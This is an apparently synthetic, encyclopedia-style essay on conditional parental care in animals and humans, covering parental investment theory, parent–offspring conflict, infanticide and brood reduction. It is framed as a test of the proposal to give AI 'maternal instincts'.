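# Conditional parental care: neglect, abandonment and infanticide as limits on parental care as a model for AI

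## Parental investment and the idea of parental care as a model

Parental care is behaviour by which a parent improves its offspring's chances of survival, for instance by feeding, carrying, warming or guarding them. Every newborn mammal needs this care because it lives on milk, and the carer is nearly always the mother. Males take part in 3 to 5 per cent of mammal species, according to Jamieson and Kohl (2026) in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*. Care is also conditional, in that how much a parent gives, or whether it gives any, depends on circumstances such as food, help and the infant's health. A mother who is starving or alone, or whose infant is weak, may feed the infant less or leave it, and in some species she may kill it.

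Most mothers nonetheless rear most of the infants they bear. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy (2001) described the bodily changes of pregnancy, birth and nursing as a system with several backups that tends to make a mother nurture her baby. By then scientists had watched wild monkeys and apes for many thousands of hours without reporting a mother who deliberately injured her own infant. Abandonment was also very rare, except in humans and in the family of small South American monkeys that includes marmosets and tamarins. Some other mammals abandon their young more often. In a long field study, the biologist John Hoogland found that wild prairie dogs, a type of burrowing ground squirrel, abandoned about 10 per cent of their litters at birth.

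Other great ape mothers support one infant until it feeds itself, so they can commit to each in turn, whereas a human mother often has a baby and several older children who all still need her. In *Mother Nature* (1999), Hrdy argued that this overlap leads to what *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* calls "ambivalent mothering".

### Two uses of the model

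Parental care serves as a model in two separate arguments. The first is that mammals' readiness to respond to others in distress began as care for helpless young and later extended to companions. *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, a study of rats that help distressed companions, starts from a version of this view that also gives a role to life in the wider social group. *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* presumes that such helping comes from evolutionarily old circuits beneath the cortex, because it appears early in life and without training. Both papers take these points as premises, and the motive for the helping is open to dispute. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, note that other researchers have questioned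 whether a rodent that frees or grooms a companion acts for the companion's sake or to end its own alarm.

The other argument is about design. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has urged developers to give artificial intelligence (AI) "maternal instincts", as TechNews reported in *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026). ABC Color's news-agency report *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) describes the idea as an alternative to the obedient assistant, in which an AI much more intelligent than people would resemble a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby. The idea is attractive because a mother is far stronger and more knowledgeable than her infant, and generally uses both advantages for the infant's good.

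The claim about origins can be true even if parents sometimes withhold care, but care for companions would then probably have inherited some of the same conditions. The design proposal requires care that people can depend on, so it matters a great deal when and why real parents withdraw theirs.

### Investment, relatedness and inclusive fitness

The biologist Robert Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving, and hence of reproducing, while reducing the parent's ability to invest in others. He measured the size of an investment by that reduction. The energy a parent spends can be a poor measure of it, because a bird that drives a predator from its nest may use very little energy but run a high risk of death. Trivers therefore counted such defence as a large investment.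 The benefit to the young is separate, and a large investment may do them little good. The definition excludes effort spent on winning mates.

In *Parenting and families*, the demographer Rebecca Sear also gives a broader definition by the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock, which covers care that reduces any part of the parent's own success, including its bodily condition and its chances of mating. Trivers's narrower definition is more useful for neglect and abandonment because it focuses on what the parent could do for other young, living or not yet conceived, with whatever it withholds from this one. A parent has to divide limited resources between present and future offspring, and between having many and giving much to each. Sear points out that equal shares may not be best even among the offspring it already has. The decision to keep caring should depend on how further care would affect the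 parent's reproductive success, not on how much it has already invested. A mother who gives up an infant after a long pregnancy has therefore not, on that ground alone, made an evolutionary mistake.

Two further terms come from the work of the biologist W. D. Hamilton in the 1960s. Relatedness, written *r*, is the chance that two relatives share a given gene through common descent. It is 1/2 between parent and child and between full siblings. Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproductive success plus its effects on the success of relatives, weighted by relatedness. Suppose a woman helps her full sister raise two children who would otherwise have died. Those two children, weighted by 1/2, add as much to the woman's inclusive fitness as one more child of her own.

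A mother is equally related to all her children, so relatedness alone gives her no reason to prefer one to another. If selection has favoured unequal treatment, the reason must be how much her care improves each child's prospects and how much it reduces those of the others. But each child is more closely related to itself than to its siblings, and Trivers derived from this a conflict between parents and offspring over how much care is enough.

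### Feelings and their evolutionary explanation

None of this implies that parents make calculations. Biologists distinguish proximate explanations, which cover how a behaviour comes about in the individual, from ultimate ones, which cover why selection favoured it. In *Why Do We Do What We Do?*, the anthropologist Ruth Mace (2024) illustrates the difference with a crying baby. The proximate explanations are that the baby is hungry and that crying is innate. The ultimate explanations are that all primates have some kind of distress call, and that crying makes her mother feed her more, which makes her more likely to survive. All of these explanations can be true at once.

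Similarly, a mother gets out of bed for her crying baby because she cannot bear the sound or because she loves the child, without estimating how many grandchildren the child will give her. Selection would have shaped this response long before, if ancestors who found the cry hard to ignore left more surviving children. An exhausted mother with nobody to help her may also feel very little for her newborn without making any calculation, even if selection shaped the circumstances in which mothers feel this way.

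Human parents do sometimes weigh their decisions consciously. Hrdy writes as if two systems guide a mother. One consists of conscious decisions about money, custom and the future. The other grows out of contact with the baby. For example, the baby's sucking raises the mother's level of the hormone prolactin, and with it her protectiveness. Both systems are proximate causes. Poor odds of survival also do not simply switch attachment off once it has formed. Hrdy cites Nisa, a woman of the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa among whom half of all children died before adulthood. All five of Nisa's children died, and she recalled almost dying of the pain.

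### From reduced care to killing

In its mildest form, conditional care means that a parent gives one infant less food, warmth or attention than another. Neglect is a shortfall serious enough to endanger the infant, and abandonment is the end of all care by the parent. Infanticide is the killing of an infant, and neonaticide is the killing of a newborn within its first day. The boundaries between these categories are loose. Discover's *Maternal Instincts* describes how Hrdy's dog bore a litter with one perfectly formed runt. Hrdy kept putting the pup to the teat, but each time she returned, it had been pushed away. Without her the runt would probably have died, though its mother never attacked it. Jamieson and Kohl add that the same animal may respond to infants with care at one time and with neglect or aggression at another.

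Estimates of how common infanticide is depend on how it is defined. A conventional definition requires a direct and significant contribution to the infant's immediate death. In *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, Hrdy and Hausfater preferred a far wider definition, which covers any case in which members of the same species lethally cut short parental investment. They treat contraception, abortion, killing and underfeeding a child as related behaviours that differ in the stage at which investment stops. This definition is useful for studying what a parent gains or loses by stopping, but less useful for studying how the behaviour comes about. The physical and mental processes behind a miscarriage have almost nothing in common with those behind a deliberate killing.

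### Three readings of a case

Until the 1970s, most biologists regarded the killing of infants as either abnormal behavior caused by crowding or captivity, or a way of keeping populations in check. Hrdy and Hausfater recount that opinion changed once biologists began to ask what an individual might gain by killing infants. There are now three ways to interpret a parent's failure to care.

On the first explanation, withdrawing care is an evolved strategy. Parents who withdrew care in such conditions left more descendants, on average, than parents who persisted, so selection favoured the response. Hrdy and Hausfater call the lethal form parental manipulation. Because the advantage is only an average, the strategy can still leave a particular parent with fewer descendants.

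The behaviour may instead be a by-product of an adaptation for something else. Some filter-feeding fish, for example, occasionally swallow their own relatives along with their food. In mammals, a stress response that evolved to deal with danger might suppress care as a side effect. Jamieson and Kohl report that in rodents, certain brain cells that promote neglect of pups receive direct input from cells associated with stress. But the same wiring would also suit a strategy of giving up on pups when conditions are bad, so we cannot tell from anatomy alone which explanation is right.

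Finally, the case may be a breakdown, in which illness, injury or unnatural surroundings disrupt the mechanisms of care and leave the parent worse off. Hrdy and Hausfater use the term "social pathology" for killing that on average lowers the killer's fitness.

They also listed predictions for each of their classes of infanticide. The table adapts their predictions for parental strategy and pathology, and adds predictions for infanticide as a by-product.

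| | Evolved strategy | By-product | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which young suffer | Those with poor prospects, or whose rearing endangers the mother or older siblings | Those that happen to set off the other behaviour | Those that are near and vulnerable, whatever their prospects |
| When | Mostly just after birth, before the parent has invested more | When the other behaviour is active | At any age, following illness or disturbance |
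| Parent's lifetime reproduction | Higher than if it had persisted | Lower in this respect, but the other adaptation more than makes up for it | Lower |

The bottom row is the hardest to fill in, but doing so would settle most disputes. When Hrdy and Hausfater wrote in the 1980s, nobody had worked out how much infanticide harmed or benefited every party in even one animal population. Researchers have to compare what a parent achieved by ending care with what the same parent would have achieved by continuing it. The prairie dogs that abandoned litters tended to be underweight. If these mothers went on to raise few young, their poor condition might be the cause, and abandoning the litter might still have been the best they could do. Mace calls such correlations the bane of research on evolutionary function. Researchers avoid this problem in birds by adding or removing eggs at random, but they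 cannot run a comparable experiment on human parents.

An alternative is to calculate the best strategy and see whether people follow it. Mace describes how the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones did this for the spacing of !Kung births. Short intervals raised infant mortality and long ones reduced the number of births. He calculated that mothers would have the most surviving children if they gave birth about every four years, which was also the median interval that the demographer Nancy Howell had recorded. This is much better evidence than the observation that a behaviour looks useful, which Mace considers a weak basis for any claim about function. It is still not conclusive. Birth intervals shortened among !Kung who settled in cattle camps, where mothers no longer had to carry their infants on long journeys, but more food or less sexually transmitted infection might also explain the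 change.

Claims about human infanticide often fall short of this standard. Hrgović (2025), in *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, places stillbirth, infant death, neglect and infanticide on a single continuum and describes withdrawals of investment as "not random or pathological phenomena but complex adaptive responses". But the paper assumes a common evolutionary cause from the outset and deliberately leaves mechanisms aside. Poverty may well raise all of these rates, but it also kills infants through disease and bad food without any parent withdrawing investment. The paper also cites an analysis in which mental illness was more common among mothers who killed children over six months old than among those who killed younger children, which suggests that at least some of the later killings are breakdowns rather than adaptive responses.

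It is equally unsafe to infer that mothers who kill their newborns are following a reproductive strategy. Nautilus reports that two researchers, Ciani and Fontanesi, think such mothers had "no psychopathologies" and that the killings made evolutionary sense because they saved resources for later children. The absence of a psychiatric disorder is evidence against one kind of breakdown, but showing that the killings were a strategy would also require evidence that these mothers went on to raise more children than they otherwise would have.

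### Scope

The subject here is parents and their own young, mainly in mammals and especially humans. In most mammals, the animals that kill infants are usually unrelated to them. The best-known form is sexually selected infanticide, first observed in Hanuman langurs, a South Asian monkey. A male from outside drives out a group's resident male and attacks the unweaned infants. A mother who has stopped nursing becomes fertile again sooner, so the newcomer has an earlier chance to breed. Those killings, and the abuse or killing of children by step-parents, raise different questions, because the attacker has no genetic stake in the victim and has usually never cared for it. They are included below only for comparison.

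An evolutionary explanation of neglect or infanticide does not justify either. If selection favoured a behaviour, ancestors who showed it left more descendants, but we cannot infer from this whether the behaviour is right or whether a society should tolerate it.

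## Theory: when evolution favours giving less to offspring

Evolutionary theory includes two claims about the limits of parental care that writers often conflate. The first is that a parent sometimes leaves the most descendants by giving an infant little or nothing. The second is that selection favours infants who seek more care than their parents have evolved to give. Either can be true without the other. An infant may be so weak that more copies of even its own genes would survive if its mother saved her strength for its siblings. A mother and a thriving toddler may be in conflict over one more month of nursing, although the child is in no danger of neglect.

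### A rule for rearing an infant or giving it up

Suppose a mother can either rear a newborn or abandon it. Let *b* be the amount by which her care raises the infant's chance of reaching adulthood. Let *c* be the number of other offspring, living or not yet conceived, that she can expect to lose by giving that care. If all surviving offspring are equally valuable to her reproductive success, she does better to rear the infant when

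*b* > *c*

Relatedness is 1/2 on both sides, so it cancels and does not appear. A textbook summary, Oxford University Press' *Chapter 12 Summary*, gives the rule in words and measures the cost, *c*, by the further offspring a parent would probably have if it abandoned its present ones and bred again. Strictly, *c* is the difference between the later offspring a mother would have if she abandoned this infant and those she would have if she reared it, since a mother who rears an infant will usually have others later too.

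As an invented example of the rule, suppose a woman of 20 can expect to raise 4 later children if she abandons her newborn and 3.5 if she keeps it, because nursing delays her next pregnancy and wears her down. Keeping the newborn means 0.5 fewer later children on average, but it will die without her. She can therefore expect more surviving children by rearing it if it is healthy and has a 0.7 chance of growing up in her care, but fewer if it is sickly and has only a 0.3 chance.

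A woman of 40 with the same sickly newborn can expect 0.4 more children if she abandons it and 0.35 if she keeps it. Rearing it reduces her expected future children by an eighth, as it did for the younger woman, but for her that is only 0.05 children, so she does better to rear it.

In general, if a mother's reproductive value is *R* and rearing an infant reduces it by a fraction *f*, she should rear the infant when the gain from doing so, *b*, is greater than *fR*. As *R* falls towards zero, so does the gain needed to make rearing worthwhile. This is the reasoning behind terminal investment, the hypothesis that parents give more to present offspring as their chances of future reproduction fall.

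The derivation assumes that *f* stays roughly constant with age and that the only other offspring at stake are future ones. Either assumption can easily fail. If nursing at 40 would end the woman's fertility, she would lose the full 0.4, and the sickly infant would no longer be worth rearing. An older mother is also more likely to have small children already. If the new baby forces her to wean a two-year-old early and cuts that child's chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.6, her loss rises from 0.05 to 0.35. Researchers who test terminal investment in records of mothers by age therefore need to know who else depended on each mother.

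Help can change both sides of the rule. A grandmother who carries the baby and brings food might raise the sickly infant's chance from 0.3 to 0.4 and lower the 20-year-old's cost from 0.5 to 0.2, which reverses the result.

| Mother and infant | Gain *b* | Cost *c* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, healthy infant, no help | 0.7 | 0.5 | Rear |
| Aged 20, sickly infant, no help | 0.3 | 0.5 | Give up |
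| Aged 20, sickly infant, grandmother helps | 0.4 | 0.2 | Rear |
| Aged 40, sickly infant, no other small children | 0.3 | 0.05 | Rear |
| Aged 40, sickly infant, a two-year-old still nursing | 0.3 | 0.35 | Give up |

The effect of an infant's health is less obvious than the table suggests, because *b* is how much care improves the infant's chance of survival, not the chance itself. Extra feeding might raise a robust baby's chance from 0.90 to 0.92 and a frail one's from 0.4 to 0.6, in which case *b* is larger for the frail baby. Royle, Smiseth and Kölliker (2012), in *The Evolution of Parental Care*, describe models in which selection favours care most strongly where the young would mostly die without it. A weak cry could thus be a cue for more care if the infant can still be helped, or for less if it can't. Whether parents favour a weaker or a stronger child therefore doesn't test the rule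 unless someone has estimated how much difference the care would have made.

Some evidence from animals fits the prediction about future reproduction. Royle and colleagues cite a survey of 216 North American fish species in which the species with highly developed care tended to be short-lived, but a comparison of species cannot show that individual parents adjust their care. Better evidence comes from the hihi, a New Zealand songbird whose nestlings have much less influence over how much their parents feed them when those parents are likely to breed again the same year.

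### Number, size and sex of offspring

Abandonment is all or nothing, but most investment comes in degrees. The biologists Christopher Smith and Stephen Fretwell (1974) asked how a parent with a fixed amount of food should divide it. If the parent has *M* units and gives *x* units to each offspring, it can produce *M*/*x* of them. If each then survives with probability *w*(*x*), the expected number of survivors is *M* × *w*(*x*)/*x*. Suppose a mother has 12 units:

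| Units per offspring | Number of offspring | Chance that each survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

She does best with four offspring at 3 units each. Beyond 3 units, a further unit adds less to an offspring's chance of survival than the average unit already received, so she does better to give the food to another offspring. Each of the four has a 0.4 chance of dying, twice what it would be if she had only two. The model therefore predicts that a parent will give each offspring less than would be best for that offspring, even when food is not unusually short and no offspring is weak.

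The best balance between number and size of offspring depends on ecological conditions, as Simons (2007) notes in *Selection for increased allocation to offspring number under environmental unpredictability*. Comparisons between species often failed to show the inverse relation between number and size that the model assumes. One difficulty is that species of different sizes differ in the resources available for reproduction. *The offspring-size/clutch-size trade-off in mammals* (2006) corrected for this and found the expected relation in mammals.

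Smith and Fretwell treated all offspring as alike, but Trivers and the mathematician Dan Willard (1973) considered sons and daughters separately. In many mammals a strong male fathers many young and a weak one fathers none, while most females breed whatever their condition. If a mother's condition affects her young into adulthood, a well-fed mother can expect more grandchildren from a son and a poorly fed mother more from a daughter. Selection would then favour mothers who bear more of the sex likely to give them more grandchildren, or who care for that sex more after birth. Anthropologists have applied the idea to people by substituting wealth or rank for bodily condition, in some cases to explain why families killed newborn girls. The substitution works only if sons have many more children than daughters in rich families, and fewer in poor ones.

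### Trivers's theory of parent–offspring conflict

The analysis so far covers only the parent's reproductive success. Trivers (1974) applied the same analysis to the offspring. Let *B* be the gain in an infant's survival from a little more care, such as another week of nursing, and *C* the resulting loss in survival among the mother's other offspring.

*B* and *C* both count in full for the mother, so selection favours mothers that stop giving care when *B* falls below *C*. The infant's relatedness to a full sibling is only 1/2, so a loss of *C* among its siblings counts as *C*/2 in its inclusive fitness, and selection favours infants that seek care until *B* falls below *C*/2. Mother and infant are therefore in conflict while *B*/*C* is between 1/2 and 1. Both gain from more care when the ratio is above 1 and from stopping when it is below 1/2. If the mother's later offspring have a different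 father, they are the infant's half-siblings, with a relatedness of 1/4, and the conflict continues until *B*/*C* falls to 1/4.

If *B* = 0.3 and *C* = 0.4, the ratio is 0.75. A mother who continues nursing gains 0.3 of a surviving offspring and loses 0.4, so she does better to stop. An infant with full siblings gains 0.3 and loses half of 0.4, so it comes out 0.1 ahead if she continues. If *C* rises to 0.7, the infant's loss rises to 0.35, and it also does better if she stops. An infant with half-siblings loses only a quarter of 0.7, or 0.175, so it still gains from more milk.

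Trivers expected the ratio to fall as an infant grows. A newborn mammal benefits enormously from a small amount of milk. An older infant drinks more, which places a greater burden on the mother, but benefits less from the milk because it can increasingly feed itself. Mother and infant therefore agree at first that nursing should continue, disagree around weaning, and finally agree that it should stop.

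The same arithmetic applies to abandonment. The sickly newborn of the unaided 20-year-old had a gain of 0.3 against a cost of 0.5, a ratio of 0.6. She does better to give it up, but its own genes do better if she keeps it. If its chance of survival had been 0.2, the ratio would have been 0.4, and with full siblings to follow there would have been no conflict. A mother's own balance of gain and cost explains why she would abandon an infant. The theory of conflict covers only the cases in which the infant's balance favours a different outcome from hers.

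Mother and infant can also disagree about how much care she should give at any one time. Kennedy and Higginson (2025), in *Brinkmanship in intragenomic conflict*, use a simple curve of diminishing returns to model how two siblings divide a resource. The elder's best share is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the weight given to the younger's success relative to the elder's. A mother weights the two equally, so she does best to give each half. The elder does best with two-thirds if the younger is a full sibling and four-fifths if it is a half-sibling. Royle and colleagues distinguish conflict over how a parent divides food within a brood from conflict over how much it keeps back for later broods, but the same reasoning applies to both.

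### Conflict during pregnancy

Trivers suggested that the conflict might begin before birth, and the biologist David Haig (1993) developed the idea for human pregnancy. The placenta releases the hormone human placental lactogen into the mother's blood. The hormone makes her less responsive to insulin, so her blood sugar stays high for longer after a meal and the fetus can take more of it. The mother responds by producing more insulin. Haig interpreted this as an escalating contest in which each side's hormones have evolved to counteract the other's. This would also explain why the placenta makes such large amounts of hormones that have little net effect on the mother.

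Haig and Mark Westoby had already proposed that genes inside the fetus could conflict with each other. A few mammalian genes are imprinted, meaning they work only if they come from a particular parent. If a female has young by several males, a gene that a fetus inherited from its father is unlikely to be present in her next offspring, so selection on that gene is little affected by what the mother loses.

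Experiments on mice fit the theory well. The gene *Igf2* works only when it comes from the father, and it produces a growth factor that helps the fetus extract resources from its mother. When researchers switched off the paternal copy, pups were born at 60 per cent of normal size, whereas switching off the maternal copy made no difference. A second gene, *Igf2r*, works only when it comes from the mother and removes the same growth factor. Pups without a working maternal copy were 20 to 30 per cent larger than normal. These results are some of the best evidence for the theory because the two genes have opposite effects on growth, as predicted. Royle and colleagues caution that the evidence for many other imprinted genes is less clear.

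The timing of birth may be another point of conflict. Furness (2025) argues in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* that fetuses benefit from a slightly longer pregnancy than is best for their mothers. In the last weeks of pregnancy, the mother uses energy at close to the highest rate her body can sustain, and a very large baby is more dangerous to deliver. Furness analysed about 3.55 million single births in the United States in 2022. The average baby weighed 3,272 grams, but deaths in the first weeks were least common among babies of 3,500 to 3,700 grams. The average pregnancy lasted 38.45 weeks, but deaths were least common among those born at 39 to 40 weeks.

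The result for birthweight is stronger than the one for pregnancy length. The median pregnancy lasted 39 weeks, already within the safest range, so premature births may account for much of the gap in the averages. Neither result includes the effects on the mother. To show that her optimum is lower, researchers would have to find that, other things being equal, mothers of heavier or later babies had fewer surviving children over their lives.

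Conflict over timing also requires that both mother and fetus can influence it, and Furness has better evidence for this. Studies of relatives attribute 11 to 35 per cent of the variation in the length of pregnancy to the fetus's genes and 13 to 23 per cent to the mother's. In one study of women whose first baby was born very early, those who then changed partners were 33 per cent less likely to have another very early birth than those who did not. The father's genes can affect the length of a pregnancy only through the fetus, but a new partner may also change the woman's circumstances.

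Kennedy and Higginson modelled a conflict within the fetus between genes inherited from its mother and genes inherited from its father, in which escalation harms the fetus itself. The maternal genes have the advantage, partly because if the fetus fails, its mother can spend the resources on a later sibling that may carry the same genes. When each offspring has a different father, the paternal genes would do best if the fetus took all of the disputed resource, and the maternal genes if it took two-thirds. The fetus ends up with 75 to 80 per cent. The result is theoretical, and Kennedy and Higginson call for experiments to test it.

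### Can a gene for demanding more care spread?

The biologist Richard Alexander (1974) thought that Trivers was wrong and that parents must win the conflict with their offspring. *Parent offspring conflict and manipulation* traces the idea of parental manipulation to his theory of how parents shape their offspring's behaviour to suit themselves. One of his arguments was that a gene that makes a child take more than its mother should give will, when the child grows up, make its own children do the same to it. Over the generations, such a family would have fewer descendants.

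Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, work through the genetics of an imaginary breed of sheep in which each ewe bears one lamb a year for two years. Suppose again that extra nursing raises the first lamb's chance of survival by 0.3 and lowers the second's by 0.4. A rare gene makes first-born lambs insist on the extra nursing, and we assume for now that they get it. Half the lambs with the gene are first-born, and they gain 0.3. The other half are second-born, and they lose 0.4 only if their elder sibling also has the gene. For full siblings the chance of this is 1/2, so the second-born lose 0.2 on average. Lambs with the gene therefore do better on average than those without it, and the gene spreads even though each ewe who gives in raises 0.1 fewer lambs.

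Alexander was right that selfish lambs grow up to have selfish lambs, but the calculation already includes that cost as the loss to second-born carriers, and the cost is too small to stop the gene from spreading. Richard Dawkins made this reply in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), and formal models by Geoffrey Parker, Mark Macnair and others soon supported it. Alexander withdrew the genetic argument in 1979.

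### Why squabbling is weak evidence

Seeing young animals scream at their parents did much to shape Trivers's theory. Weaning in baboons can involve weeks or months of daily struggles and loud cries, even though baboons otherwise have good reason to keep quiet. Trivers thought such disadvantageous behaviour was hard to explain unless mother and infant had different genetic interests.

The primatologist Jeanne Altmann (1980) offered another explanation from her study of yellow baboons. For the first four months, infants were in contact with their mothers mostly while the mothers were travelling, and later mostly while the mothers were resting or grooming. Conflict first appeared at about the time of this change. Altmann proposed that mothers who push infants away are teaching them when to nurse, and that infants soon learn to wait for a convenient moment, which would benefit both. Maestripieri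 (2002), in *Parent–Offspring Conflict in Primates*, replies that mothers and infants can disagree about both the timing and the total amount of care, and that the total may fall only after weeks of struggle.

Montserrat Gomendio's 1991 study of rhesus macaques shows how hard it is to settle the matter by observation. In the month when mothers began mating again, they rejected their infants more often, and the infants tried more often to reach the nipple but succeeded about as often as before. Gomendio concluded that the most intense conflict did not coincide with a change in investment. Maestripieri responds to such results by arguing that greater effort on both sides may have cancelled out. That is possible, but counts of nursing cannot test the theory if it is compatible with both a fall in nursing and no fall.

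Parental investment is hard to measure because Trivers defined it as a loss of other offspring. Researchers can count how often a mother rejects her infant or how many minutes it spends on the nipple, but these counts may not reliably indicate how much milk it gets, let alone how nursing it affects the chances of an infant she has not yet conceived. Fighting within a family also doesn't show that its members' reproductive interests differ. When an older chick kills a younger one, the mother may benefit, because the death reduces the brood to a size that the food supply can support.

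Royle and colleagues therefore ask for evidence that the best level of investment differs between parent and offspring, and that a shift in investment raises the reproductive success of one while lowering that of the other. Long-term records of wild Soay sheep in Scotland meet both conditions. Larger litters increased the number of offspring mothers produced over their lives but reduced the lifetime success of each lamb. In three species of turtle, selection on the young favoured larger eggs than selection on their mothers did. Neither example involves squabbling, since lambs cannot choose the size of their litter and the young turtles have not yet hatched.

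### Who prevails

Alexander also argued, more simply, that a parent can impose its will because it is bigger and stronger than its offspring. The genetics does not rule this out. In 1995 the biologist Charles Godfray distinguished how far the best outcomes for parent and offspring differ, which he called the battleground, from how the conflict ends. Trivers's inequalities describe only the battleground, so they do not predict how much care an infant will receive.

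The predicted outcome depends on who controls the food. In one group of models, by Parker and his colleagues, the young compete for food directly and waste energy. Parents who supply a little more reduce this waste, and investment settles between the parents' optimum and the offspring's. In Godfray's models, the parents control the food but cannot see how hungry each offspring is. Begging lowers a chick's fitness, so only a hungry chick gains overall from begging hard. Parents can therefore use begging to judge need, and they give about the amount that is best for themselves.

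Turtles fit Alexander's prediction, as their egg size is very close to the mother's optimum. Canaries apparently fit it too. In an experiment with 21 pairs, researchers swapped broods between nests. Chicks that begged more than their foster parents' own young got little extra food and grew more slowly. Royle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that nobody yet knows whether either group of models describes what happens in nature.

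Even a much weaker offspring may have power over its parent. Bergstrom and Bergstrom imagine a lamb that, if its mother weans it too soon, bleats until it attracts a wolf. A rational lamb would not carry out such a threat, but a lamb with a genetically fixed response would, and its mother would then do better to keep nursing than to lose it. If separate genes control the behaviour of lambs and ewes, and mutations change one of them at a time, any weaning age between the lamb's optimum and the mother's can be stable. If the genes are so close together on a chromosome that sheep always inherit them together, only the mother's optimum is stable. Alexander's conclusion can therefore be right under special conditions, although his genetic argument for it was wrong.

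None of these outcomes removes the reason for the conflict, because a chick that accepts what its parents bring would still benefit from more food. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024) observe in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species* that evolved solutions usually reduce the visible harm from a conflict but leave its source in place.

The lamb can use the danger of its own death to get more milk only because the model assumes that the ewe does better to nurse her first lamb than to let it die. If a mother would do better to let her infant die, the same danger gives her no reason to keep caring for it. A human newborn cannot feed itself or follow its mother, so it is in a far weaker position in a conflict over abandonment than an older infant is in a conflict over weaning.

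## Comparison across species: abandoning, killing and eating young

If selection has shaped when parents give up on their young, species that live in different conditions should differ in how readily they do so. Researchers test such predictions with comparative studies, in which they score many species for a behaviour and for conditions that might explain it, then look for an association between the two.

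Shared ancestry complicates comparisons across species. If ten related species of gull all feed their largest chick first because they inherited the habit from one ancestor, a simple tally would count ten cases of a habit that evolved only once. Researchers therefore use statistical models that include the species' family tree and allow for resemblance between close relatives.

Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016), in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds*, compared 143 bird species, using results from 306 studies, to explain why some parents feed the chick that begs most while others ignore it. A hoopoe mother, for instance, sometimes pushes food into the beaks of larger, silent chicks while the smaller ones beg. In good conditions, parents generally gave more food to chicks that begged more. In poor conditions, they responded less to begging and more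 to size. Parents favoured smaller chicks in only 2 of 120 species.

This fits the rule for giving up an infant if extra food does little for a weak chick in a bad season, but the study did not measure whether it does. Caro and colleagues also mention the simpler possibility that in poor conditions all the chicks are hungry and beg at similar rates, so parents cannot use begging to choose between them.

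### Infanticide by females

*The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals* (Lukas and Huchard, 2019) makes a similar comparison. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free-Ranging Dog* (Vanderheyden, Chaignon and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results. Observers had reported infanticide by females in 89 of the 289 species sampled (31 per cent). It was more common in species that live in groups and, in the wild, in species that live in harsh environments. The killers were usually pregnant or had dependent young. Close kinship between the females did not reliably protect the victims.

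Lukas and Huchard concluded that females kill mainly to remove competitors of their own offspring. If they killed for food, they would eat their victims and would kill whether or not they were breeding. Depending on the species, the killer's offspring may gain a place to breed (prairie dogs), milk (seals) or social rank (hyenas).

This explains why most victims are other females' young. A female who kills a neighbour's pup leaves more for her own, but one who kills her own pup loses an offspring and needs a larger gain elsewhere to make up for it. The pattern also depends on the definition, because Vanderheyden and colleagues, like many researchers in this field, count only killings by animals other than the parents.

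We therefore cannot use the 89 species to estimate how often mothers kill their own young, and the same conditions may not predict when they do. Living in a group brings a female closer to rivals' infants, but it may also bring her help with her own. The count is also biased toward species that people have watched for longer, because a single sighting is enough to include a species.

### Spare chicks and brood reduction

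Researchers have monitored blue-footed boobies, a kind of seabird, on a Mexican island since 1989, and their work provides some of the best figures on parents that produce more young than they can always rear. The chicks in a brood hatch about four days apart, and the elder usually dominates the younger. When food is short, the elder pecks its sibling more and takes more of the food. The younger chick may starve, or leave the nest and die when neighbouring adults attack it. The parents do not obviously intervene.

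Biologists have proposed two main benefits of a spare chick. It may be insurance, replacing an older sibling that dies, or an extra that the parents can rear only if food is plentiful. Bizberg-Barraza, Rodríguez and Drummond (2024), in *Parental overproduction allows siblicidal bird to adjust brood size*, measured both benefits in 5,998 broods of two. The younger chick fledged alongside its sibling in about 60 per cent of broods and after its sibling's death in about 6 per cent, so roughly 90 per cent of its value to the parents was as an extra. Brood reduction was more likely when the sea was warm, a sign of fewer fish.

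The insurance figure is, if anything, too high, because some of the younger chicks would have survived even if the elder had lived. In broods of two, a chick was also more likely to die if its sibling had died. Of the younger chicks that outlived the elder, 52 per cent died within six days. This may be because parents abandon a brood once only one chick is left, or because parents who are bad at finding food tend to lose both chicks.

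In *Long-term insights into who benefits from brood reduction*, Drummond, Rodríguez and Ortega (2025) followed 4,677 broods of two chicks. Both chicks fledged in 71 per cent of broods and one died in 16 per cent. In 3 per cent, one chick died first and the other died later. The researchers inferred that parents had abandoned another 9 per cent because both chicks died within nine days of each other.

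Mothers seem to benefit most from the loss of a chick. Those who lost one had an estimated 64 per cent chance of surviving to the next breeding season, compared with 47 per cent for those who reared both. Fathers, who bring roughly a quarter of the food, showed no clear difference. The surviving chicks did about as well as chicks from intact broods in body condition, lifespan and later breeding.

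These results are unusually good evidence for an evolved strategy because they cover the parent's later survival and breeding. Mothers whose broods shrank survived better, although we would expect them to survive less well because broods tend to shrink when food is scarce. However, the comparison is not an experiment, and the mothers who survived and bred the next year produced no more fledglings than the others. The parents' role is also indirect, since a sibling or a neighbour kills the young.

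### Fish that eat their own eggs

Filial cannibalism, in which a parent eats its own eggs or young, is especially common in fish whose males guard the eggs. According to the energy hypothesis, a guarding male eats some of his eggs to get the energy to care for the rest or to breed again. A male who eats the whole clutch gives up the current brood but may do better with the next.

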